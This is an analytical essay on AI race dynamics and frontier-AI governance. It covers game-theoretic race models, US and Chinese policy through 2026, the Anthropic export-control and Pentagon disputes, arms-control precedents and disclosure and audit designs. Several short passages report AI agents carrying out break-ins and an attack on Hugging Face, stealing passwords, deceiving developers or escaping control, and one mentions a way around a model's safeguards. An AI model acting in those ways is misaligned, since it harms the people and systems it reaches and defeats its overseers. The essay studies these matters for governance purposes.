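$$(0.5 - x)(A - B) > c.$$

The left side is what a state gains by racing when its rival is careful, before counting the risk. Here it is 2, so the game becomes a stag hunt when $c$ passes 2. With $c$ still at 1, the first table would also become a stag hunt if the loser's gain rose from 2 to 7, or if racing added so little speed that a careful state kept a 40% chance of winning.

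A stag hunt can still require a lot of trust. Suppose a state thinks its rival will regulate with probability $q$. In the second table, regulating is worth $6q + (1-q)$ and racing is worth $5q + 3(1-q)$, so the state should regulate only if $q$ is above two-thirds. If the loss from catastrophe were 10 instead of 3, that threshold would fall to 20%.

People who agree about the danger of AI can still disagree about which game the states are in, because they value victory differently. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, compares the gain from winning, $W$, with the loss from disaster, $D$. If one state pauses, the other should pause too when the chance of disaster is above $W/(W+D)$. This threshold is 50% if disaster is as bad as winning is good, and 10% if it is nine times as bad.

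*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches a bleaker result, in which rival states cut safety to the bare minimum. It measures a state's security as its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's, because the paper treats defeat as an immediate threat and losing control of AI as a later one. This measure leaves out disaster, so the result holds only for governments that ignore that risk.

### The security dilemma

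A state that only wants to protect itself may still frighten its rival. The rival arms in response, and both end up less safe although neither planned to attack. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) argued that this security dilemma is milder when defence has the advantage over attack, and when preparations for defence look different from preparations for attack.

Defensive uses of AI are hard to tell apart from offensive ones. A government might train a model to find flaws in the software that runs its own power grid, but the same model could find flaws in a rival's grid. The rival cannot tell from satellite images of the data centre which use the government intends. A state that would regulate if its rival did therefore looks the same as one that would race regardless. It is less clear whether AI favours attack or defence, since defenders may get the best models first.

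Some precautions are easier for a rival to interpret. For example, a state threatens nobody by requiring its developers to test whether a model tries to escape human control.

### "Racing to the precipice"

Real governments can choose how careful to be, and some start ahead of others. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that most later work on AI races extends. The players are $n$ teams, which could be companies or countries.

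- Each team has a capability, a number drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$. A large $\mu$ means that skill matters more than cutting corners.
- Each team chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
- A team's score is its capability minus its safety. The highest score wins.
- The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$.
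- A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and $1 - e$ if another team's AI works. The enmity $e$ runs from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capability, with the leader ahead by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the other team can win by choosing a level just below $s - \Delta$, which gives it a payoff of almost $s - \Delta$. If it lets the leader win, it gets $s(1-e)$. The leader can therefore afford precautions only up to the point where these are equal:

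$$s - \Delta = s(1 - e), \quad \text{so} \quad s = \frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

If two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the lead is 0.3. With enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity is 0.5, safety rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. With a lead of only 0.1 and full enmity, the chance of disaster would be 90%. The danger grows as the race gets closer and as the teams dread losing more, even though both know exactly what they are risking.

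Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the average risk over all possible capabilities. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when $\mu = 2$.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
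| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More hostility between teams always makes the race more dangerous, and adding teams usually does too. But adding teams can reduce the danger when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

Surprisingly, the race is safest when the teams know nothing, because a team that does not know where it stands has less reason to take risks. If this held in general, it would be a problem for regulators, who need to find out what developers can do but might increase the danger if rivals found out too.

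### Luck, secrecy and the chance to respond

In that model, the state with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, with a parameter $m$, called decisiveness, that sets how much a small lead raises a state's chance of winning. A state that is 0.1 ahead wins about 52% of the time when $m = 1$, 65% when $m = 6$ and 99% when $m = 50$.

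Races between states are usually more dangerous when a small lead can decide them. Knowing a rival's capability makes a race safer on balance than secrecy does, unless the race is very decisive, because states that discover a wide gap compete less hard. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, this knowledge becomes more dangerous than secrecy when $m$, which measures how decisive a small lead is, rises above about 6.

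They illustrate both effects with Cold War cases. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about his country's missile production, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 long-range missiles to its own 40, but by 1965 it had more than 1,000. In space, openness sped up the race. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in full view in October 1957, and the Americans, who were close behind, hurried a satellite into orbit within four months.

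In both models, states choose only once. Openness looks even better when rivals can watch each other and respond. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the leading firm's capability runs ahead of safety, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. The firms always race if the risk is low and may race or hold back if it is moderate, but racing at full speed is no longer stable if the risk is high. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can temporarily hide new capabilities, because a firm that speeds up can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

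Abraham and colleagues point out that a state can normally deter cheating by threatening to retaliate in the next round, but that the contest to develop AGI may end once someone builds it. Restraint then depends more on how much each state benefits in the meantime. If careful development brings large benefits every year and AGI is probably far off, a state that cheats risks losing many years of those benefits.

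Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks how long an agreement to pause AI development could last. Computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a state that cheats needs less and less time to overtake its rival. In Gan's invented scenario, a cheating follower needs 12 months to catch the leader at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months two years later. The agreement stops being worth its monitoring costs after about 19 months. Halving those costs extends this to 32 months, while doubling them means the agreement isn't worthwhile even at the start. The reasoning suggests that a pause would need better monitoring the longer it lasted.

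### When one state is ahead

The payoff tables assume equal rivals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a leader and a laggard. Each can race, with a 15% chance of disaster if it wins, or "pause", which here means developing slowly and with complete safety. The outcome depends on how bad disaster is compared with the benefit of winning safely.

When two equal states are in a race where the winner takes everything and a small lead matters a lot, the formulas give a prisoner's dilemma if disaster is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Each state then does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both paused. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, the game is a stag hunt, in which each state would pause if it expected the other to pause. Above 8.9 times, each would pause even if the other raced.

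If one state is far enough ahead to win 88% of the time when both pause, the leader pauses and the laggard races whenever disaster is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as winning is good. The leader still wins about 62% of the time and avoids adding to the risk, while the laggard has little hope of winning unless it skimps on safety. An agreement between unequal states might therefore have to offer the weaker state more than safety.

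*The IAEA Solution* describes a bargain in which the laggard gives up one dangerous line of development and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. Both sides can have reason to keep the deal without enforcement, but if the prize for leading is large, this works only when the gap between them is neither too wide nor too narrow.

People who fall behind seem to behave like the laggard in these models. In a laboratory game reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who had fallen behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. They also reacted to their opponent's choice in the previous round. Officials have advisers and more time to think, so this is only weak evidence of how governments would act. *Safety Not Guaranteed* adds that a laggard may avoid the risk if the rivals are only moderately hostile,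 or if it is too weak to gain much by taking it.

A leader that slows down keeps its lead for a while, because followers have less to copy as they close the gap. In Gan's example, a follower that starts six months behind initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's ideas, so it needs 12 months to catch up after the leader stops. A leading state may therefore have some room to regulate alone for a limited time.

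### What the models take for granted

All these results depend on safety slowing a developer down. It often does, since a month of testing delays release by a month. But carelessness causes delays too, as OpenAI found when it had to deactivate the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. Abraham and colleagues add that small accidents could turn the public against AI and stall a country that tried to hurry. If careful developers lose little speed, $x$ is close to one half and there is little reason to race.

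How much a state would gain by winning the race is more controversial. People who favour racing often expect AGI to give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate every other state. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that a small lead would be enough. The winner might need to be far ahead, and rivals could prevent that by copying its methods, stealing its models or sabotaging its data centres. The paper starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which a state gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. It then lowers the payoff for both racing from 2 to 1 because of the risks, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because domination is unlikely. With these changes, a state gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back.

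The numbers only rank outcomes, and a lead of several months could be worth much more if AI speeds up AI research enough to widen it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such rapid progress would also make the AI harder for anyone to control. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) goes further, arguing that the belief that AI promises overwhelming military power makes states want to race but also makes racing extremely dangerous, because a state about to lose might start a war to stop the winner.

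The incentive to regulate also depends on who suffers from an accident. Armstrong and colleagues assume that a disaster hurts every competitor equally, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes, but in the model in *To regulate or not* (2019), it hurts only the developer that took the risk. If only the racing state bore the loss of 3 in the second payoff table, regulating would be better whatever the rival did: 6 instead of 5 against a careful rival, and 4 instead of 3 against a racing one. The states would no longer need to trust each other, as they do in the stag hunt, because a careful state could not suffer from its rival's accident.

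The tables also assume that a second racing state adds no risk, so restraint achieves nothing once the rival has started. If the cost doubled to 6 when both raced, each would get 0, and a state facing a racing rival would get 1 by regulating. This assumption matters when a government says its own restraint would be pointless. However, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that races become more dangerous when the loser's precautions matter as well as the winner's. In their model, the two states share responsibility for a fixed amount of risk, so each has less reason to be careful. If they share it equally, enmity is 0.9 and neither knows its own capability, each chooses only 55% as much safety as it would if only the winner's precautions mattered, unless it was already choosing maximum safety.

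Finally, a state's choices depend on the interests of people and companies within it. Roussel and colleagues mention that an American president's party faces an election every four years, which can favour a quick success over long-term safety. Companies also have their own reasons to hurry. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three competing labs that take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming research to AI that surpasses human scientists, with an assumed 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised the labs' own joint payoff would stretch this to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4%. Foreign rivals play no part in that result, so a government might be able to slow some of the race by itself. But Gan warns in the paper on agreements that some domestic limits can raise the risk worldwide if they slow the leader late on and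 let a foreign rival catch up when both have very powerful AI.

Politicians who listen to AI companies may weaken a rule to please them and then blame a foreign rival. Someone who saw only the weak rule could easily think an arms race caused it, when the cause was lobbying.

### How talk of a race can start one

In a stag hunt, a state's expectations about its rival can decide the outcome. In the second payoff table, each state should regulate if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to regulate. Suppose both put the chance at 75%. Then one government announces that a race has begun and that it must win. If the other lowers its estimate to 60%, it should start racing. The first government will see this and conclude that it was right, although neither country's technology or interests have changed.

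Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that talk of a race to AGI could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. They thought no such race was under way, because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries and many developers published their models. They cited a 2025 study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, which found that neither China's public statements nor the available evidence on its spending showed it was racing to AGI. That evidence is now more than a year old.

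The atomic bomb shows how much a mistaken belief about a rival can matter. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing to support the bomb had he known Germany would fail to build one.

The argument for avoiding the word "race" is strongest when governments would prefer mutual restraint but are unsure whether their rivals will hold back, because they can lose the chance of restraint by announcing that it is impossible. Avoiding the word would not stop a rival that had already decided to race, or help in a true prisoner's dilemma, where each state races whatever it expects the other to do.

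## How governments have treated AI they consider strategic

If governments fear losing an AI race, they are likely to regulate least where AI is most useful to their armed forces. Their record partly fits this prediction. Legislators have left military AI out of most AI laws, and the Trump administration has resisted binding rules for frontier developers. But the same administration made a leading American developer take its best models offline, and excluded the company from military work because it would not drop its own restrictions.

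### Laws that leave out the military

The EU's AI Act exempts AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government or a private company runs them.

The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. The Act does not apply to software that identifies vehicles in drone footage while only armies use it, but if the company also sells it to a police force to investigate ordinary crime, that use must meet the Act's requirements. A frontier model with civilian customers likewise remains under the Act even if soldiers also use it.

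This exemption is weaker evidence of an arms race than it looks. The EU's treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state, so EU legislators had little power over it, whatever they thought of China or Russia.

Other governments have made similar exceptions. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI leaves out national defence and lets countries exempt activities that protect national security. President Biden dealt with military and intelligence uses in a separate memorandum in October 2024. California's SB 53 doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public, so they don't apply to a model that an army or laboratory uses only internally.

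Armed forces still have to obey the laws of war, and the Pentagon has had its own policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. But under such policies the organisation that wants the weapon also decides whether it is safe enough, and no independent agency can reject it the way the FDA can reject a drug.

### American policy from January 2025 to October 2026

Of the six main steps the US government took in this period, only the export-control letter placed a new legal duty on a frontier developer.

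| Date | Step | What it required of developers |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's AI order | Nothing; it ended a duty to report safety tests |
| December 2025 | Order against state AI laws | Nothing; it set federal lawyers against the states |
| 2 June 2026 | Order on testing frontier models | Nothing; developers may offer their models for testing |
| 12 June 2026 | Export-control letter to Anthropic | A licence before any foreigner could use two models |
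| 29 September 2026 | White House accord | Internal controls and outside audits, without legal force |
| 4 October 2026 | Super Intelligence Force | Nothing yet; its report is due within 120 days |

Biden's order had required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training runs and safety tests. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Three days later, in the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he told officials to find and undo anything done under Biden's order that stood in the way of "global AI dominance", though the new order named no rival country.

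The White House's December order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describes the United States as "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and argues that American companies must be free of cumbersome regulation to win. Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered most onerous and deny some broadband money to the states that had them. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, and the Senate had voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 against a ban on such laws, so the administration had to rely on lawsuits and funding.

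Fear of losing a race explains only part of that order. Trump also asked for a national law that would override state AI laws but spare their child safety rules. That exception fits the race argument, because child safety rules do not slow frontier research. But the only state law the order singles out is Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, and Trump's stated objection to it was ideological bias. The ban concerns decisions such as hiring and lending, and would have little effect on who builds the most capable model.

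The June testing order shows how little delay the administration would accept. Trump had been expected to sign a nearly identical draft in late May, with AI executives invited to watch, but he abruptly postponed it (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026). He said he did not want to get in the way of American leadership. The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer's other partners received it, and some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), allows up to 30 days and states that nothing in its testing section authorises a mandatory licence.

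A 30-day test before release would probably reduce the United States' lead only slightly. Epoch AI found that Chinese developers trailed American ones by an average of seven months. If that is the current gap and every American model came out 30 days later, the lead in released models would fall to about six months and stay there, because developers can train the next model while officials test the last one. A 90-day test would reduce it to four. A rule that slowed American research by 10% would do more damage over time, shrinking the lead by about 1.2 months each year and eliminating it in just under six years if China kept its pace. The race argument is therefore much stronger against limits on research than against a short test before release.

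Officials met the large developers in August to settle how the testing would work but kept the resulting rulebook private, which annoyed smaller developers, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). A company outside those talks could not easily prepare for tests it had not seen.

Trump gave his clearest account of the race on 29 September, the day he signed the voluntary accord with the heads of the large AI companies. He promised not to limit the technology: "We can't stifle it, and we're leading by a lot." *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that he described a contest with China in which there would be no second place. The companies were already doing some of what they promised, but the accord left open the possibility of making its steps law. Elon Musk compared the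 arrangement to companies grading each other's homework, which he thought was better than each grading only its own, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026).

Five days later Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, named after the term he now wants agencies to use for AI. Its job is to coordinate federal policy and keep America in the lead. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, runs it and reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff. Other members include a senior Pentagon technology official and the head of the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers. Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* notes that the administration has not presented the Force as a conventional regulator, but the Force's report is supposed to consider both AI's risks and the government's role in managing them.

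### Taking Anthropic's newest models offline

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards against hacking. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the company had tested Fable 5 with the government and received approval to deploy it (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, The Straits Times, 2026). Three days after the release, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered the company to get a licence before letting any foreigner use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everybody.

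Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Another American company had reportedly warned officials that researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic answered that, as far as it knew, the method was to ask the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. In a statement quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models*, Anthropic added that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new frontier releases.

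The legal basis was doubtful. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* explains that the department treated remote use of a model as an export, although it had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests the department did not already have that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. On 26 June Lutnick let selected partners use Mythos 5 again, as a first step towards lifting the restriction.

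This was a harsher measure than any the EU had taken under the AI Act, and it suggests a government that wants to win the AI race more than one that simply wants weak rules. A state in a race has reason to spare its developers from rules that slow them, but it also has reason to keep their best work away from its rivals, which can mean very strict control even when that harms the company.

Another explanation is that officials may have been more willing to act against Anthropic because they already distrusted it after its quarrel with the Pentagon, which had begun months earlier. But LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* notes that relations had shown signs of improving. On 26 June a second developer, reportedly OpenAI, said it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request, and called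 this a short-term step towards wider release. The government had no power to require this, so the case shows that officials can get a company to limit a release without a law. The request also makes it less likely that distrust of Anthropic was the whole explanation.

Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block a model, but it wanted Congress to set out a transparent process based on technical facts. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, likewise accepted that officials might need to block a release in extraordinary situations, but wanted safeguards against impulsive decisions and political favouritism. Under drug law, a company can read the standard before applying for approval, whereas Anthropic received a letter on a Friday afternoon that, by its account, did not specify the danger.

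### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The earlier dispute began because Anthropic's contracts barred the military from using its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to write permission for "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts what followed, based on the court's opinion. Hegseth met Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave him until the 27th to accept the new terms. Anthropic refused on the 26th. On 3 March Hegseth declared Claude a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the department to remove it from its systems within 180 days.

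Governments usually apply that label to foreign threats. Hegseth applied it to Anthropic under two different laws, and Trump ordered the whole federal government to stop using the company's products. Anthropic said the designation cost it billions of dollars in business.

Anthropic sued in two courts, with opposite results.

- In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's views on AI safety. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and an order that barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports.
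- On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude and can forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department, but the ruling does not bar the rest of the government from using it.

The majority of the appeals judges accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions but thought the law depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and the Pentagon feared that the company could change the model to refuse a task in the middle of an operation. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reports that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in her dissent that the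 law did not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk.

The case was still open in late November. Anthropic had asked the full appeals court in October to rehear it, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court will probably agree to a rehearing, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive.

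In this dispute, the developer wanted more limits on its technology than the government did. That supports the claim that states underregulate military AI, but the government still intervened actively. The Pentagon could have just bought a different model. Instead, it added a security label, which also gave other developers a reason to hesitate before restricting what the government may do with their models.

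### A testing agency stops publishing

CAISI used to publish its assessments of what models could do. In June 2026, officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told it to stop publishing them while they carried out the new testing order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. A month earlier, the White House had made the agency take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and xAI.

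The dispute was partly about who should control testing. Some officials thought the June order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI defended the agency, which suggests that developers don't always want a weak tester. But companies may also prefer a familiar civilian agency to an unfamiliar intelligence service. David Sacks, then a White House adviser, warned that too much testing by anyone could slow releases.

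By October the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. CNA, citing The Information, reports that they would answer to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office. A White House official said the reason was poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute findings that the industry disliked. That risk is greater now that the agency publishes nothing, and Congress has already asked why the reports stopped. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, says that treating safety as a national security matter favours secrecy and pushes privacy and civil rights aside.

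Others hope that CAISSI will gain influence and money by working closer to the president. This is plausible, because the agency is so small that a cabinet department could easily ignore it. Governments also have good reasons to keep some results secret, since a detailed report on how a model breaks into power grids would help attackers, but they can still publish the conclusion without the method.

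### China's rules at home and abroad

China, the rival American officials usually have in mind, regulates chatbots more strictly than the United States does in at least one respect. Under its 2023 rules, a company must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. The content must uphold "core socialist values". Under a 2024 technical standard, at least 90% of a sample of answers must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of harmless ones.

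These rules show that a state can make its developers wait for approval and still compete at the frontier. But they mainly protect the government's control over information, so they are not evidence that China is cautious about dangerous capabilities. They do not cover a company that trains a powerful model and never offers it to the public. Like the United States, China has been strictest where its own power seemed to be at stake.

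China has also limited exports of AI. In August 2020, while Trump was pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, China added recommendation algorithms to its list of technologies that need an export licence. This gave Beijing a say in any sale that included TikTok's algorithm. But Chinese companies keep publishing open-weight models that anyone abroad can download, so the government has not tried to keep all of the country's advanced AI at home.

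### What Washington will discuss with rivals

The United States has openly rejected international control of AI. Kratsios told the United Nations Security Council in September 2025 that it rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". In February 2026 the United States voted against the proposed members of a UN scientific panel on AI, whom the General Assembly approved by 117 votes to 2. China has presented itself as a supporter of international governance and proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation in 2025, but it gives up little by supporting a body that has no power over its laboratories.

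Washington has been more open to narrow arrangements. In November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2025, Trump told the UN General Assembly that he would lead an effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons using an AI verification system. When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents.

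Such a channel could stop one government from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack. It would not slow either country's developers, and Trump made clear that he wanted little more, asking "Why would I want to do anything?" when America was leading. Some of the race models suggest that a lead is instead a reason to act, since a state that is comfortably ahead can be careful with the least risk of being overtaken.

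### Would states keep a costly agreement?

Koonin thinks a broad treaty would fail because states comply with limits only when doing so demands little of them. Governments signed repeated climate agreements and missed their goals, since the costs of cutting emissions fell on particular groups at home while the benefits were distant and shared with everyone. Limits on AI would be harder to keep because a state that broke them could gain an advantage in intelligence, cyberattacks and military planning, and the temptation would grow as AI became more decisive in war. Koonin also expects the burden to fall more heavily on open democracies, because outsiders could see whether they were complying, while an authoritarian state could cheat in secret.

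Koonin thinks voters would add to the pressure. Few people lose anything when their country gives up a nuclear weapons programme, but doctors, farmers and patients would lose something if it gave up better AI.

The record of arms control supports some of this.

| Agreement | What it achieved | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Nine states have nuclear weapons today; in 1963 President Kennedy feared 15 to 25 by the 1970s | North Korea left and built a bomb |
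| US–Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles (1987) | The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles and inspected each other's sites | The United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Almost every state has renounced these weapons | It has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | States destroyed more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons by 2023, under inspection | Syria used sarin after joining |

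Koonin's rule is hard to disprove, because whenever a state keeps a promise, one can say that it must have given up little by doing so. The United States spent roughly $40 billion destroying its chemical weapons, but it lost little military power, since it still had more useful nuclear and conventional weapons. The missile treaty is a better counterexample. Both sides gave up modern weapons that they valued, and the agreement lasted three decades. Each side could also check what the other was doing, which nobody could do under the biological convention.

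An agreement on the largest training runs would resemble the missile treaty more than the biological convention, because satellites and chip records can reveal big data centres. One on small runs would share the convention's weaknesses. The historian Niall Ferguson, whose paper Koonin cites, thinks the danger justifies a rapid US–China détente built on AI arms control. Philip Zelikow, Eric Schmidt and colleagues reply that past arms control is a poor template for AI, and would prefer allied countries to build defences together. An AI treaty would also need replacing more often than the missile treaty did, because the computing power needed for a given ability falls each year.

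Koonin would prefer the United States to stay ahead in AI. In his view, if somebody is going to build very capable AI anyway, it should be companies that answer to courts, journalists and voters. He calls regulation that slows only the West "strategic abdication dressed in the language of precaution". Clayton has similarly said that the risk of not being first is high, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026).

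This argument is serious, and strongest against rules that would hand the lead to a less careful rival. But a lead makes people safer only if the leader uses it to be careful, for instance by fixing software before rivals can attack it. The argument also depends on the accountability that is supposed to make American leadership preferable. Koonin would require frontier developers to keep records of their safety tests and incidents and open those records to a government body. Trump ended the nearest federal equivalent in January 2025, and nothing binding had replaced it by December 2026.

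Koonin does support agreements on a few uses where the harm is severe and the benefits are small: weapons that kill without meaningful human control, AI that helps design biological or chemical weapons, and AI attacks on the systems that control nuclear weapons. He takes as his model the screening of DNA orders for dangerous sequences, which gives inspectors something definite to check. An agreement on autonomous weapons would be difficult for the current US government, which blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to let the military use Claude in them.

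## Forms of oversight designed around these obstacles

A government that cannot regulate frontier AI the way the FDA regulates drugs can instead make developers publish what they know, pay private bodies to do the checking, put its own staff inside the companies, or leave the matter to the courts. Most of these designs make at least one of the five conditions easier to meet, but several make another harder.

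### Making developers publish and report

After the fight over SB 1047, state legislators shifted from liability towards transparency, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed while the new bills were pending. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations and have over $500 million in revenue. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, guard their models against theft and manage the risks of using them internally. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

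The company must also publish a report on each new frontier model at release. It has 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident. If people are in immediate danger, it must alert an authority within 24 hours.

Much like the food-safety rules for meat plants, SB 53 has each company write its own plan and lets the state punish companies that don't follow theirs. Officials therefore don't have to know how to test a frontier model, and a company can revise its plan as quickly as its models change. But a vague plan is hard to violate, so companies have a reason to promise little. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for companies this large.

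New York's RAISE Act, in the form Governor Hochul agreed to sign, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The state can fine them up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act takes effect in January 2027, so California is the only state with a year of experience with such a law.

That year is hard to judge, because the Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first summary of incident reports until 2027. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws. Companies disclose what they know, and government bodies check their claims. But California still has to build its capacity to evaluate models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The law also needs to address AI that fully automates AI research. One contributor to the paper has since joined the Office of Emergency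 Services, a small sign that a state can recruit people who know the subject.

Regulators most need to hear about near misses, since everyone will know about a catastrophe, but incident reporting rules can miss them. According to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, developers often disclosed their agents' break-ins weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. The state laws may not have required faster disclosure. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that these laws generally count an event as a critical safety incident only if it caused actual harm, such as death, injury or property loss, although they also cover some cases in which a model deceives its developer. An agent that steals passwords but hurts nobody could fall outside both categories.

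### Auditors and who pays them

An outside auditor can check whether a company's published account is true. In 2026, Illinois went further than California by requiring frontier developers to hire one. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the September White House accord also includes outside audits, and the Super Intelligence Force has given developers until 31 December to hire auditors. The accord is voluntary, so a developer that misses the date faces no legal penalty.

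Audits help with the expertise gap because private firms can pay salaries that governments can't. They help less with independence, because a company that chooses and pays its auditor can replace it the next year, and the auditor knows this. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million from Enron in 2000, roughly half of it for consulting, and approved accounts that turned out to hide enormous debts.

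Frontier AI makes this worse because there are so few potential clients. An audit firm whose only clients were two of the five leading developers, each paying the same fee, would lose half its income if a harsh report drove one away. An accounting firm with 500 equal clients would lose 0.2% if one left.

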